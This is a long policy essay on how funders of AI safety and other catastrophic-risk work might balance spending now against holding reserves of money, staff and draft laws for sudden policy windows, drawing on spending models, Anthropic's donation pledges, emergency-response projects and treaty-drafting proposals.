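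Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random. The best constant spending rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan spent about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. He ran few samples, so these figures are rough too. For a funder who is unsure about timelines, they are still a better guide than the 35 per cent in the most extreme case. They are also higher than the rates at which funders were spending at the time.

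#### The fire alarm

The calculations for the nine cases assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a reliable sign that AGI is a known, short time away. Funders who could spend 10 per cent of their money in the six months after the alarm achieved 36 per cent more expected value than with no alarm. Those who could spend 20 per cent over a year achieved 56 per cent more. These gains are relative, so a 36 per cent gain would raise a 30 per cent chance of success to about 41 per cent.

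An alarm is much like a policy window, and the model's inputs are evidence against holding a large reserve for one, although the result seems at first to favour it. Spending 10 per cent in six months and 20 per cent in a year is the same rate, so the longer alarm did better because it gave people more time. The model also assumes that money spent in a hurry achieves little. Doubling the budget during the alarm brings less than 4 per cent more research and about 7 per cent more influence, so a funder who had kept half as much would have lost very little.

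The alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it sounded, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. They do not explain why, but their inputs suggest a reason. In their model, doubling the research and influence a field has when the alarm sounds makes its work during the alarm 23 per cent more productive, several times the gain from doubling the money. They suggest that people look for trustworthy organisations to follow in an emergency, and a field has to spend earlier to have such organisations by then.

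This fits well with what happened in 2023, when people already working in Washington had more effect than groups founded that summer. But the model assumes it, so the model adds no evidence for it. The alarm is also easier to act on than a real window, because it never goes off by mistake and everyone knows it is the last chance.

A second version of the model separates spending that builds people, skills and trust from "crunching", which uses them up on short-lived work such as asking policymakers for favours. A field should use up no more than about 3 per cent of its capacity a year if AGI is likely by 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10 per cent if it is likely by 2030. A high rate of spending in the first model therefore need not empty the reserve, because much of the money goes towards developing people who will be available later.

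### Shorter timelines and faster growth

An earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, produced much lower rates. It also has a single group of donors choosing between safety research and investment, but lets them decide only once a decade. With an even chance of AGI by about 2050, the best rate peaks at 3 per cent a year. With an even chance within ten years, it is 5 per cent for the first decade and never goes higher.

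Most of the gap between 5 per cent and 35 per cent probably comes from the models' different assumptions about money after AGI. In the earlier model, donors who survive can spend whatever is left on other good things, so they have a reason to keep some. Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value. In a draft of the earlier essay that made the same assumption, the best plan used a much larger share of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it. A funder therefore has to decide whether its money will be useful after AGI before it can use either result.

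When Cook and Corlouer wrote in 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave 2040 as the middle estimate for AGI, so the middle row of their table was the natural one to read. Many people in the field now expect AGI sooner. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) assumes an even chance of it within seven years, close to the eight years in the table's top row. Dickens was deciding how to give away his savings from a job at a technology company. If he knew when AI would make his money irrelevant, he would give an equal amount each year until then, 20 per cent if that were five years away and 10 per cent if it were ten. Because he does not know the date, he spreads his money across many possible ones, giving about 20 per cent of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that.

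A timeline of seven years also roughly matches a *d* of 0.1 in the saving rule, since a constant risk of 10 per cent a year gives an even chance of losing the use of the reserve within that time. On that timeline, the earlier model would still suggest spending only about 5 per cent a year, Dickens's about 20 per cent, and Cook and Corlouer's 25 to 35 per cent. All three models imply faster spending as AGI gets closer, but only Cook and Corlouer's allows for anything like a policy window, and none covers a pandemic or nuclear policy group whose timing has little to do with AI.

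Spending has also risen since 2022. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and related work this year, over 12 times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021. Whether it is still spending too slowly depends on how much money its donors have set aside, so the old figure of 3 per cent is no longer enough reason to spend faster.

The strongest recent argument for waiting assumes the money will grow extremely fast. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson discuss a coming period in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a donor who takes this seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps tenfold to a hundredfold. AI systems could then do work that organisations now struggle to hire people for, so a donor could spend large sums quickly.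 On this argument, most philanthropic money would do more good during that period than before it.

If a reserve grew tenfold in five years, *g* would be about 0.46. If *p* and *d* added up to only 0.3, the saving rule would break down, because the expected value of waiting would rise without limit. This matters only if such growth is a reasonable forecast. When a commenter proposed returns of 50 to 100 per cent a year, based on the record of funds that bet on AI, Dickens answered that a few years of exceptional returns are not evidence of more to come. He assumes returns of 5 per cent after inflation.

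Even if the forecast is right, a donor may gain nothing by waiting. Carol N (2026) points out in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that the donors likely to join later already hold shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too. If returns to giving are logarithmic and every donor's money grows tenfold, each donor can give ten times as much, but each dollar achieves a tenth as much.

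The two sides differ widely on how much to give now. MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor give away about 5 per cent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Carol N suggests 30 to 50 per cent. Spread over the roughly three and a half years that remained, that is about 1.5 per cent a year for MacAskill and about 9 to 15 per cent for Carol N. Forethought itself lists the arrival of other donors' money as a reason to doubt the case for waiting, which it says is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy may need years of learning from real projects, which no amount of AI labour could shorten. Washington's distrust of newcomers causes the same kind of delay.

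### Money that has not arrived yet

Much of the money that might fund advocacy in the next policy window belongs to people who can't yet spend it. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. *‘Voluntary, revocable’* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that the company's filing describes the pledges as not legally binding, and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. In October, Sataua (2026) had used the last private share price to value the pledge in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

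Other money is closer to reaching charities. Anthropic employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion more. The company has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund, but it has given no timetable for grants. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait until November. Much of the employees' money may then go into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and have no deadline for paying it out.

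Jeff Kaufman anticipated this a year earlier. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (jefftk, 2025), he argued that people who share the outlook of many Anthropic employees should give before the new money arrives. Suppose others will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000 to give. If she splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving it all this year instead raises this year's budget by 9 per cent and lowers next year's by only about 1 per cent.

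His arithmetic still favours spending this year, even allowing for the possibility of a window. With square-root returns, her last dollar achieves about 2.9 times as much this year as it would next year, and with logarithmic returns about 8.3 times. Even if a window that tripled the value of money were certain to open next year, waiting would at best roughly break even. If windows open once every five years on average, the chance of one opening within the year is only 18 per cent.

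The argument also holds when the money is fairly unlikely to come. Suppose that next year others will give either $10 million or $1 million again. If we ignore investment gains, she should still give everything this year as long as the chance of $10 million is above about 13 per cent with square-root returns, or 19 per cent with logarithmic returns.

It is weaker on where the money will go. Kaufman acknowledged that employees might prefer other causes, and his example works only if the $10 million reaches the same charity. Anthropic's first commitments include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that helps non-profits use AI. Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are also hoping for employees' donations. Suppose, for illustration, that employees and the company's match give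 away 5 per cent of their $76 billion each year, and a tenth of that goes to catastrophic risks. That would be $380 million a year, eight times Toma's estimate of all private giving on nuclear issues. But all of it might go to AI research rather than nuclear policy.

New donors may not give much money to lobbying. Donor-advised funds generally have to support charitable purposes, so they are a poor source of money for 501(c)(4) groups, which can lobby without limit. Some groups may also be reluctant to take money from people with a stake in a company the groups want regulated. A donor who can give to 501(c)(4) groups from her own taxed income therefore has less reason to expect new donors to replace her.

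For work that the new donors are likely to support, the situation resembles Trammell's two-funder model. Restrictions on selling shares force the new donors to be patient, so existing donors should pay for the early years. The months before spring 2027 look especially valuable, because a new Congress takes office in January and the FRONTIER Act will be under discussion before most employees can give. But the groups still need time to hire. If a group already has all the money it can use this year, giving it more will only move the reserve into its bank account.

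The best early gifts are therefore those that help a field use later money. Kaufman makes this point from experience running a biosecurity project, which took time to expand. A manager or grantmaker hired at the end of 2026 could be useful by the time large donations start to arrive. Kaufman and his wife increased their giving from half their income to 81 per cent in 2025, drawing on savings, according to *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (jefftk, 2026). He argues there that this is a critical period for preventing disaster from powerful AI. That reason would justify giving early even if Anthropic's employees donated nothing.

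Existing donors would take a risk by holding nothing in reserve. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. The FTX Future Fund's grantees learned in 2022 how quickly a donor's promises can fail. A serious AI accident could open a policy window and cut the value of AI shares in the same week, leaving the field short of money just as officials started asking for help. Some of the reserve should therefore be in assets that would hold their value after such an accident.

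## How can people, proposals and money be kept ready?

Money is the easiest resource to hold in reserve but, for policy work, often the slowest to use. A foundation can leave $3 million in an index fund for ten years with almost no effort, but a new group that receives it during a policy window may need 18 months to produce useful advice. An experienced analyst can visit a committee office the afternoon a window opens, but someone has to pay her salary every year until then, and she may leave first.

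| Form of reserve | Cost in quiet years | Time until it helps | How it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare time of working staff | Part of a salary | Days | Slowly, while they keep working on the subject |
| Fellows inside government | One salary each | None, if their office handles the issue | Placements end after a year or two |
| Experts employed elsewhere | A list, some training and exercises | Days or weeks | Quickly, unless someone keeps in touch |
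| Standing emergency team | Several salaries, plus drills | Days | Quickly, if members have nothing to do |
| Draft laws and treaties | A few weeks of a lawyer's time | Days | Figures within months, structure over years |
| Uncommitted money | The good work it could have paid for | Days for a group with staff, many months for a new one | Slowly, unless markets fall or the donor loses interest |

These are rough estimates, and the forms of reserve depend on one another. A draft bill is of little use without someone to explain it to legislators, and money has no effect until a competent group receives it.

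### People who can switch to urgent work

A think tank with ten analysts could keep a tenth of each person's time free of fixed projects. That adds up to one full-time analyst, or about $140,000 a year at the Arms Control Association's 2021 cost per employee. When a policy window opened, the analysts could use that time immediately and then postpone less urgent work. The think tank's funders would have to allow this, since a grant that requires four specific reports by June would leave the analysts no spare time in May.

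Some of this already happens informally. A commenter on *Case for emergency response teams* (2022), a proposal by Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech, lists several times when people from different organisations met to decide how to respond to a new government process. These processes included the European Union's plans to regulate AI and Britain's plans for a national resilience strategy. Such networks cost almost nothing, but they reach only people whom the members already know and trust.

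Fellows inside government, like those Horizon had placed in Senate offices by 2023, respond even faster because they already work for the people writing the law. But they answer to the offices that host them, so the field cannot move them when a different committee takes up the issue. The field also has to find new fellows every year to replace those whose placements end.

Experts who have other jobs cost much less to keep ready. The largest American example is the Medical Reserve Corps, a federal programme of volunteers, most of them medical professionals, set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Undark (2021) reported that by January 2021 states were increasingly using these volunteers against COVID-19. Emory University's *Emory Medical Reserve Corps* puts the national network at more than 200,000 people, and the Emory unit's volunteers must keep taking part to remain eligible for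 deployment. One unit described by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution trains every month, and 576 of its volunteers gave 17,256 hours during the pandemic.

That is about 30 hours each. In that time a nurse can give a lot of vaccinations, because the local health department has already organised the work, but a lobbyist could hardly take a bill through committee. Call-up therefore suits short, well-defined tasks, such as checking the technical definitions in a draft over a weekend. During COVID-19, for example, British academics reviewed hundreds of new scientific papers within days of their release to help the civil service keep up. A field could prepare by asking 50 specialists in advance which questions they could answer at short notice.

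### ALERT and Sentinel

Kulveit and Leech wanted a more ambitious standing organisation, called the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team (ALERT). They based it on Epidemic Forecasting, a volunteer project from 2020 that modelled COVID-19 and advised legislators and international bodies. The project was mainly short of managers who also understood research. It worked only because the core members already knew one another, and Kulveit and Leech thought it would have done much better if the team had trained together beforehand.

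The proposal called for 30 to 50 reservists who would keep their ordinary work. It rejected a full-time team because the best candidates would give up too much by being "benched" while they waited for a disaster. Each reservist would be more than 90 per cent likely to be able to switch to an emergency with two days' notice, and would attend an exercise of one to two weeks every year. A small permanent staff would watch for threats and maintain a legal entity that could receive money and hire people immediately.

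By October 2022 ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, but it never became a working organisation. Nuño Sempere describes in *History and origins of the Sentinel project* how he revived the idea in a smaller and cheaper form. He never received the original list of reservists. The old project sent them a link to a new sign-up form, but most did not fill it in, so most of the reserve was lost in the handover before any of them had faced an emergency.

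Sentinel, as he renamed it, had a forecasting team to spot dangers and an emergency team of nine to respond to them. Sentinel's *Emergency response team* describes the ideal reservist as a "capable stray", an independent person who can drop other projects and perhaps travel at short notice. Part of the team met during and after Iran's strikes on Israel in 2024. The forecasters had warned a week ahead and again the day before, and the team learned from the meeting how to gather faster, but nobody took any action. Sempere later wrote that he felt much better about Sentinel's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than about its ability to do anything about one.

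In *Sentinel* (2025), Sempere and his co-founder, Rai Sur, called their original reserve team unnecessarily limiting and hard to expand. They had given emergency response less priority that year because they lacked money. Their new plan included an alert system that would record what each volunteer could do ($130,000 for the first year), a head of emergency response ($150,000 a year), three drills ($45,000) and a $100,000 fund they could spend within 24 hours. These items total $425,000 in the first year, more than the whole organisation's running costs at the time, which were $300,000 a year.

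Sentinel's forecasting side did much better. Its five part-time forecasters cost about $85,000 a year, and the newsletter grew from 552 to 3,936 subscribers in a year. Sentinel was still publishing its weekly brief in June 2026.

Neither project directly tests a reserve for policy work, since both aimed mainly at responding to disasters. One commenter on the original proposal thought an emergency team for AI would do much the same work as existing AI policy groups. A policy reserve would also need different people. Someone with no employer or fixed commitments can travel abroad at short notice, but a legislator is more likely to take a call from someone who has held a relevant post for years. ALERT's organisers thought outsiders with research and data would find it unusually hard to influence relations between great powers, so the model looks least promising for nuclear policy.

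### Why specialists need work in quiet years

Sentinel's forecasters had something to publish every week, while its reservists had only an occasional exercise. The forecasters were also paid, which may explain much of the difference in how long the two groups lasted, but there are good reasons to expect people with regular work to last longer as a reserve.

An analyst loses contacts as officials change jobs. At the rate of decay that Cook and Corlouer assume, an analyst who stopped meeting officials would have less than a third of her influence left after five years. When an aide leaves, the analyst has to meet the new one, who has little reason to see her unless she has something useful to offer. A brief on this year's defence bill is a much stronger reason to meet than the possibility that they may need each other in an emergency.

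Knowledge also goes out of date. An AI specialist who stopped work at the end of 2023 would have missed the state laws and the attack on Hugging Face. Arms control changes more slowly, but a specialist who never works on verification will struggle to judge a new scheme for counting warheads by satellite. Ambitious people also dislike waiting, and those with the best alternatives will probably leave first.

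Keeping specialists in reserve also costs much less if they do useful work between windows. Suppose an idle specialist costs $140,000 a year and windows open every five years on average. Keeping her ready then costs $700,000 per window. If her ordinary work is worth 80 per cent of what she costs, the net cost falls to $28,000 a year, or $140,000 per window.

Between policy windows, an expert held in reserve has to do work close to what she would do in a window. An expert on the safety of pathogen research keeps her skills by advising on laboratory rules, but would lose some of them by writing general articles about health. Her organisation also has to make sure she can stop this work when a window opens. Sentinel asks its reservists to tell colleagues on their other projects in advance that an emergency comes first. A think tank could similarly agree with its funders that, for example, it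 may deliver a report three months late if Congress takes up a major bill on the subject.

### Chatham House's plan for an AI crisis

The most detailed recent proposal for preparing policies comes from Chatham House, a think tank in London. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes a strong international agreement on AI close to impossible in ordinary times, but that a crisis might briefly make one possible. The paper uses interviews and published research to compare the responses to three earlier crises.

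During the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks were failing in all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. Governments made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation, turned an existing body into the Financial Stability Board, and agreed on the Basel III rules for how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little say in these reforms, though the crisis hurt them too.

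The second is WannaCry, malicious software that locked files for ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A security researcher stopped its spread by buying an internet domain name. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical reputation let it coordinate the response. The government then centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. The attack led to very little international regulation, which the paper attributes to the lack of an institution with authority over the problem.

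COVID-19 showed that a crisis does not always lead to cooperation. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, countries competed for vaccines, and disputes over the origin of the virus led them to blame each other rather than cooperate. The paper concludes that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting agreements if it has a clear cause, harms all the major powers about equally, and falls in an area with respected experts and existing institutions.

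Three cases cannot show which of these conditions matter most. The financial crisis met all of them and COVID-19 met few, so any one of the differences might explain the results. The condition about institutions is also hard to apply before an event. In 2020 the World Health Organization had staff, emergency procedures and nearly every country as a member, and it is easier to call it too weak now that it has failed. Still, the conditions help a planner judge which events to prepare for. The attack on Hugging Face mainly harmed one company, so by these conditions it was a poor basis for a treaty, even though it revived interest in Congress.

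#### Treaties off the shelf

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties that governments could adopt quickly after a crisis. Countries need to agree in advance on each treaty's core, including its scope, main obligations, terms and roughly how they will check compliance. The rest needs to come in separate parts, so that negotiators can choose those that fit the crisis and amend them later. Existing bodies need to be able to enforce the treaty, at least at first.

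One example of a proposal prepared in advance is the agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States led work on a full draft years before enough countries were ready to support it. Informal talks let countries explore ideas without committing to an official position. In 2016 they adopted the agreement as the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

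The example shows that a draft can remain useful for years while the politics change. But the negotiators were amending a treaty that had worked for decades, and AI has no equivalent treaty. The amendment also wasn't a response to a sudden crisis.

A harder problem is that the first condition requires countries to agree on the main obligations in advance, and the paper's own starting point is that the United States and China cannot do so. The paper proposes separating agreement on a text from any promise to adopt it. Diplomats might find it easier to discuss what a treaty would contain if nobody had to sign it, pay for it or give up any power yet. This is plausible for duties such as reporting accidents, but much less so for inspections, because China will not accept outside access to its companies' models and training methods. Narrow drafts may therefore be the most useful. The paper also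 suggests extending existing arrangements, such as the Financial Stability Board's crisis procedures, to AI-caused shocks, which would not require a new treaty.

#### Crisis roles for AI security institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to test advanced models. The paper recommends that governments give these institutes formal duties in a crisis and the funding to carry them out. Their staff already have working relationships with AI companies and with each other. Institutes in allied countries could also form rapid-response teams to diagnose a failure and advise several governments at once, much as the World Health Organization brings together doctors from different countries during an outbreak.

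Governments would decide in advance which events trigger emergency powers. These powers might include demanding data from a company quickly or temporarily restricting the use of a model, subject to court review. The institutes would in effect be a government-funded talent reserve. Their experts would keep their skills current by testing models in ordinary years, and would have a legal duty to switch to response work in an emergency.

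A government can also dismantle such a reserve. The Trump administration changed the role of the American institute in 2025, and gabsherm lists two federal advisory bodies, on AI and on cyber security, that have gone dormant or been dissolved during an investigation. A mandate in legislation would be safer than one that depends on a minister or president. Non-profits can help by drafting that legislation and employing experts who lose their government posts.

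### Matching drafts to scenarios, and keeping them current

A smaller project in 2026 applied similar thinking to American law. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, offered fellows places to work with McKenna Fitzgerald of RAND on a stock of policies for future windows. One part identifies events that might open a window and describes the politics that would follow each, and the other sketches a response to each event, including the legal powers it would need. Earlier fellows had worked on AI-assisted biological attacks and on mass unemployment caused by AI.

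Fitzgerald expects the main obstacle in such a window to be a lack of vetted drafts rather than a lack of political will. Congress's refusal to fund pandemic preparedness when costed plans were available is evidence against this. But her method could also help when political will is lacking, because a planner who describes the politics after each event may notice that a proposal has no likely sponsor, or that it needs a cheap version for a Congress that does not want to spend.

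Matching each draft to one scenario is also risky, because the real event will probably differ from all of them. If advocates prepare for an attack on the power grid and a model disrupts hospitals instead, they can still use a section on reporting incidents, but not one written around electricity companies. It makes sense to start by drafting the parts that many scenarios share.

Different parts of a draft go out of date at different speeds. Sums of money change fastest, as they did in the US Treasury's 2008 rescue plan. Technical thresholds can last longer than expected. The FRONTIER Act, for example, uses the same computing threshold as Biden's 2023 order. Lists of sponsors can become useless after a single election. A bill that amends an existing law may stop making sense when legislators change that law, as Colorado's did with its AI act within two years.

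If each draft had a 20 per cent chance every year of needing major changes, only about a third would still be usable after five years without maintenance. Updating them is cheap. If a lawyer costs $140,000 a year and each draft takes her two weeks a year, she could maintain about 23 drafts at roughly $6,000 each a year. Fellowships are a good way to produce first drafts, but fellows move on, so someone else has to take responsibility for maintaining each draft.

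Updates also give the owner a reason to see officials again. Gabsherm recommends keeping proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and circulating them so widely that aides remember them when the problem becomes urgent. A long bill that only its author has read may provide the text that is needed first when a window opens, but still lose to a three-page memo that everyone knows.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

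The Patient Philanthropy Fund was set up to hold money for a rare and important moment. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, started it in 2021 with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Under the plan in Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the money would at first be invested in a low-cost global share index, and a four-person committee, including Trammell, would decide when to spend it. The fund would become independent once it reached $100 million, or after ten years if it then had at least $10 million.

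Investment growth alone won't make the fund large enough. At 7 per cent a year, $1 million would grow to about $2 million by 2031, and would take about 34 years to reach $10 million and 68 to reach $100 million. The fund therefore depends on donors who are willing to add to it without knowing what it will pay for.

Giving What We Can's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* reports that the fund does make small grants each year, worth less than 1 per cent of its assets, to gain experience of grantmaking. Recipients have included a British think tank working on extreme risks and Toma, for her study of nuclear funding after MacArthur left. The grants provide practice, as work in quiet years does for analysts, but very little of it, since at the fund's starting size they would total less than $10,000 a year.

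Rojc (2021), in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace “Patient Philanthropy”*, objected that foundations and donor-advised funds already hold trillions of dollars that they could spend in a disaster. He thought they would lack the will to spend it. He suggested that each patient philanthropy fund choose one threat, support the careers of people who study it, and recruit its managers from among them. That would address the fund's main weakness as a reserve for policy windows, which is that a committee watching every risk to humanity may not notice when a Senate committee becomes interested in DNA synthesis, or know whom to pay if it does notice.

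MacArthur's departure was close to the kind of event the fund exists for. Rojc quotes Trammell as expecting the fund to do the most good after need rises sharply or funding falls. But the fund had only about $1 million, which could have covered Toma's forecast shortfall of $5 million a year for about ten weeks.

### Moving money quickly

Fast Grants started with no reserve. In March 2020 Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen worried that the National Institutes of Health was moving too slowly to fund research on COVID-19. Fortune (2023) reports that they settled on the idea in a five-minute call. The programme opened about ten days later under the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

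Reviewers promised a decision within 48 hours on grants of $10,000 to $500,000. The work had to be capable of helping within six months, but scientists could spend the money as they saw fit (Inside Philanthropy, *Fast Money*). The organisers had expected a few hundred applications at most but received 4,000 within a week. During 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants (RealKM, 2021), an average of about $190,000 per grant.

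The founders later surveyed the recipients and reported the results in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of those surveyed, 32 per cent thought the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without it. Recipients have reason to give a funder favourable answers, and they may not know what other money they would have found. Even so, 64 per cent is surprisingly high for scientists at established universities. Yale's school of public health, for example, could not provide timely funding for a saliva test its researchers had developed, though the university had an endowment of more than $30 billion.

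Fast Grants is evidence that wealthy donors can raise money in the middle of a crisis, which weakens the case for holding money in reserve. But the donors had help from an existing university centre that could handle the payments, and only scientists who ran laboratories and were already working on COVID-19 could apply. A policy funder could copy that rule and offer two-day decisions only to groups with staff already working on the bill. It would have far fewer than 4,000 applicants and could prepare most of the decisions beforehand.

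The United Nations goes further with its Central Emergency Response Fund, which governments pay into in advance so that UN agencies can start relief work before a separate appeal has raised any money. The agencies already have staff, supplies and accounting rules, and disasters are frequent enough to keep them in practice. A policy reserve might go unused for years, so its managers would have to rehearse.

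Funders can prepare by agreeing to conditional grants in advance. For example, a funder could promise a biosecurity group $500,000 for two extra analysts and a senior adviser, and release it as soon as Congress held three hearings on pandemics within a month. The group could line up candidates before the money arrived. A fixed trigger will sometimes release money when there is talk but no real chance to change policy, or fail to release it when there is a chance, so the funder may want to let one named person override it.

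Some funders also delegate, giving a budget to individuals, often called regrantors, who can make grants without waiting for a committee. Asparouhova (2023) profiles several fast or delegated schemes in science funding, including one run by the FTX Future Fund, which ended when FTX collapsed. Sentinel got some of its first money from a regrantor. On the *ALERT* page of Manifund, a website for funding projects, Joel Becker offered Sempere $5,000 from a budget that Becker had to allocate by the end of the year.

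Becker noted that he was friends with Sempere and had given almost no thought to who should lead the project. He also recalled, without much confidence, that Open Philanthropy had hesitated over similar teams because it set a very high standard for their leaders. Delegation is fast because one person decides using what they already know, but the decision is also subject to that person's blind spots. That hardly matters for $5,000, but for a grant to lobby Congress, a funder might let delegates approve up to $50,000 alone and require a second opinion within two days for larger amounts.

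### Money that cannot pay for lobbying

Even a large, well-invested reserve that can be released quickly may be in the wrong legal form to fund lobbying. Under US tax law, a private foundation must pay a penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying, including grants earmarked for lobbying. It may give general support to a public charity, which can then choose to lobby, but only within its own low limit.

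A private foundation can fund nearly everything a field needs in quiet years, since little of that work counts as lobbying. But when a bill is a few votes short, the most useful purchase may be $1 million of open lobbying. A 501(c)(4) group could do that lobbying, but the foundation cannot pay for it without incurring a tax, and its donors cannot take their money back. Donors who want a reserve for lobbying therefore have to keep that money outside the foundation from the start and give up the tax deduction on it.

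## When does planning around policy windows go wrong?

Advocates who build a reserve are betting that policy windows are opened by events outside their control, and that they can only prepare for them. Building a reserve looks like a mistake if advocates can open windows themselves, or if governments make most useful policy while the public isn't paying attention. A field that quickly gains attention and money can also use them in ways that harm it.

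### Can advocates open a window themselves?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that AI policy groups should spend more now on changing officials' minds. Its author describes policymakers moving through four stages: hearing that serious people are worried, becoming convinced, pushing for action, and pushing even when doing so hurts them. He guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. Researchers far outnumber advocates in the American field, and he therefore wants it to have as many advocates as researchers, or even three times as many.

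The essay cites a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders at a summit on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. Of 14 kinds of work, advocacy and policy came first as most in need of significantly more resources, and technical safety research tenth. But the organisers had mostly invited people with a similar outlook, as one critic complained. They also asked about the field's priorities, not whether advocacy makes a window more likely. The survey shows that many leading figures agree with the essay, which is weak evidence that it is right.

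The essay's best example comes from Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI formed a cross-party group of members of parliament who signed a public statement. This led to a series of hearings on the risks of superintelligence. The main source is ControlAI's own account, and hearings fall far short of a law. The essay also mentions the International Campaign for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to demand a ban and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Many countries have joined the resulting treaty, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

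According to the essay, an event changes people's minds only if they already believe it would be a sign of danger, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. This is its answer to the objection that AI advocates could save their money and wait for a disaster, since aviation and nuclear power got much of their safety regulation after accidents. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the author found that ministers' advisers took cyberattacks more seriously but went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype. He admits that his own think tank was too slow to take advantage of the announcement.

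He also doubted that a convincing enough warning would come in time. The reaction to the attack on Hugging Face suggests he was too pessimistic about this, but no federal law followed, which fits his claim that an alarming event is not enough.

Suppose a field has $5 million in reserve, expects a policy window every five years on average, and receives another $5 million. The chance of a window within five years is 63 per cent. If value grows with the square root of spending, adding the new money to the reserve makes a window 41 per cent more valuable. Spending it on advocacy instead would do as much good only if it raised the chance of a window to 89 per cent, equivalent to one about every two years, which seems hard to achieve. But if returns fall as steeply as Cook and Corlouer assumed for influence, doubling the reserve makes a window only 15 per cent more valuable, and advocacy would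 need to raise the chance only to 73 per cent.

So advocacy is a better use of money once a field has a modest reserve, especially if it can't hire quickly. The case for advocacy would be stronger still if this comparison counted what existing staff could achieve in an extra window without new money. But nobody knows whether $5 million can raise the chance of a window by ten percentage points. The essay cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best-tested methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Its author concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from different people. That takes years of steady work, so a burst of spending is unlikely to open a window.

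### What can policy groups achieve in quiet years?

Whittlestone suggests measures that governments might want for their own reasons. A minister who cares about economic growth might pay for AI tools that speed up vaccine development, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. A government team that tests AI models can find useful applications for them and help with national security. Preparing for AI-assisted attacks on power stations makes sense whatever a minister thinks about extinction. Whittlestone insists that the benefits be genuine and warns against passing off a safety measure as something else.

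She offers these as aims and gives no results. The state AI laws of 2025 and the survival of Britain's AI institute suggest that such work can succeed on a modest scale. Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have moved more slowly. Biosecurity experts have long recommended screening as a cheap way to make dangerous viruses harder to obtain, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it was still not mandatory by mid-2026. When few people are paying attention, it seems easier to get a measure into a plan than into law.

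Quiet work has two other weaknesses. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* points out that an official who adopts a recommendation without understanding the danger it addresses will struggle to defend it once it becomes inconvenient. Companies also have an advantage when the public isn't watching. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics, according to a count the essay cites.

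Still, quiet work is sometimes the only way to make a law effective. The European Union was due to begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models in August 2026, and its AI Office needs advice on what to demand from companies. If advocates saved their money for the next big bill, they would leave that job to the companies' lawyers. This is a good argument against saving so much that ordinary work suffers, but a much weaker one against keeping some staff time free.

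### Can a fast response make policy worse?

Officials in a hurry may improvise or copy a rule that fits the problem poorly, and a field with a draft ready can offer them something better. But the policy analyst Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence relatively seriously, thinks even prepared proposals could lock governments into the wrong approach. He also doubts the US government's competence and motives.

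*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* replies that this is mainly a disagreement about probabilities. It argues that if the chance of AI taking over is about one in two, doing nothing is far more dangerous than acting too early. This doesn't fully answer Ball, because a bad law that blocks a better one also does more harm when the stakes are that high. A more practical answer is to put an expiry date in any law that Congress passes in haste. Legislators would then have to return to the subject, giving advocates a scheduled window, though their opponents could prepare for it too.

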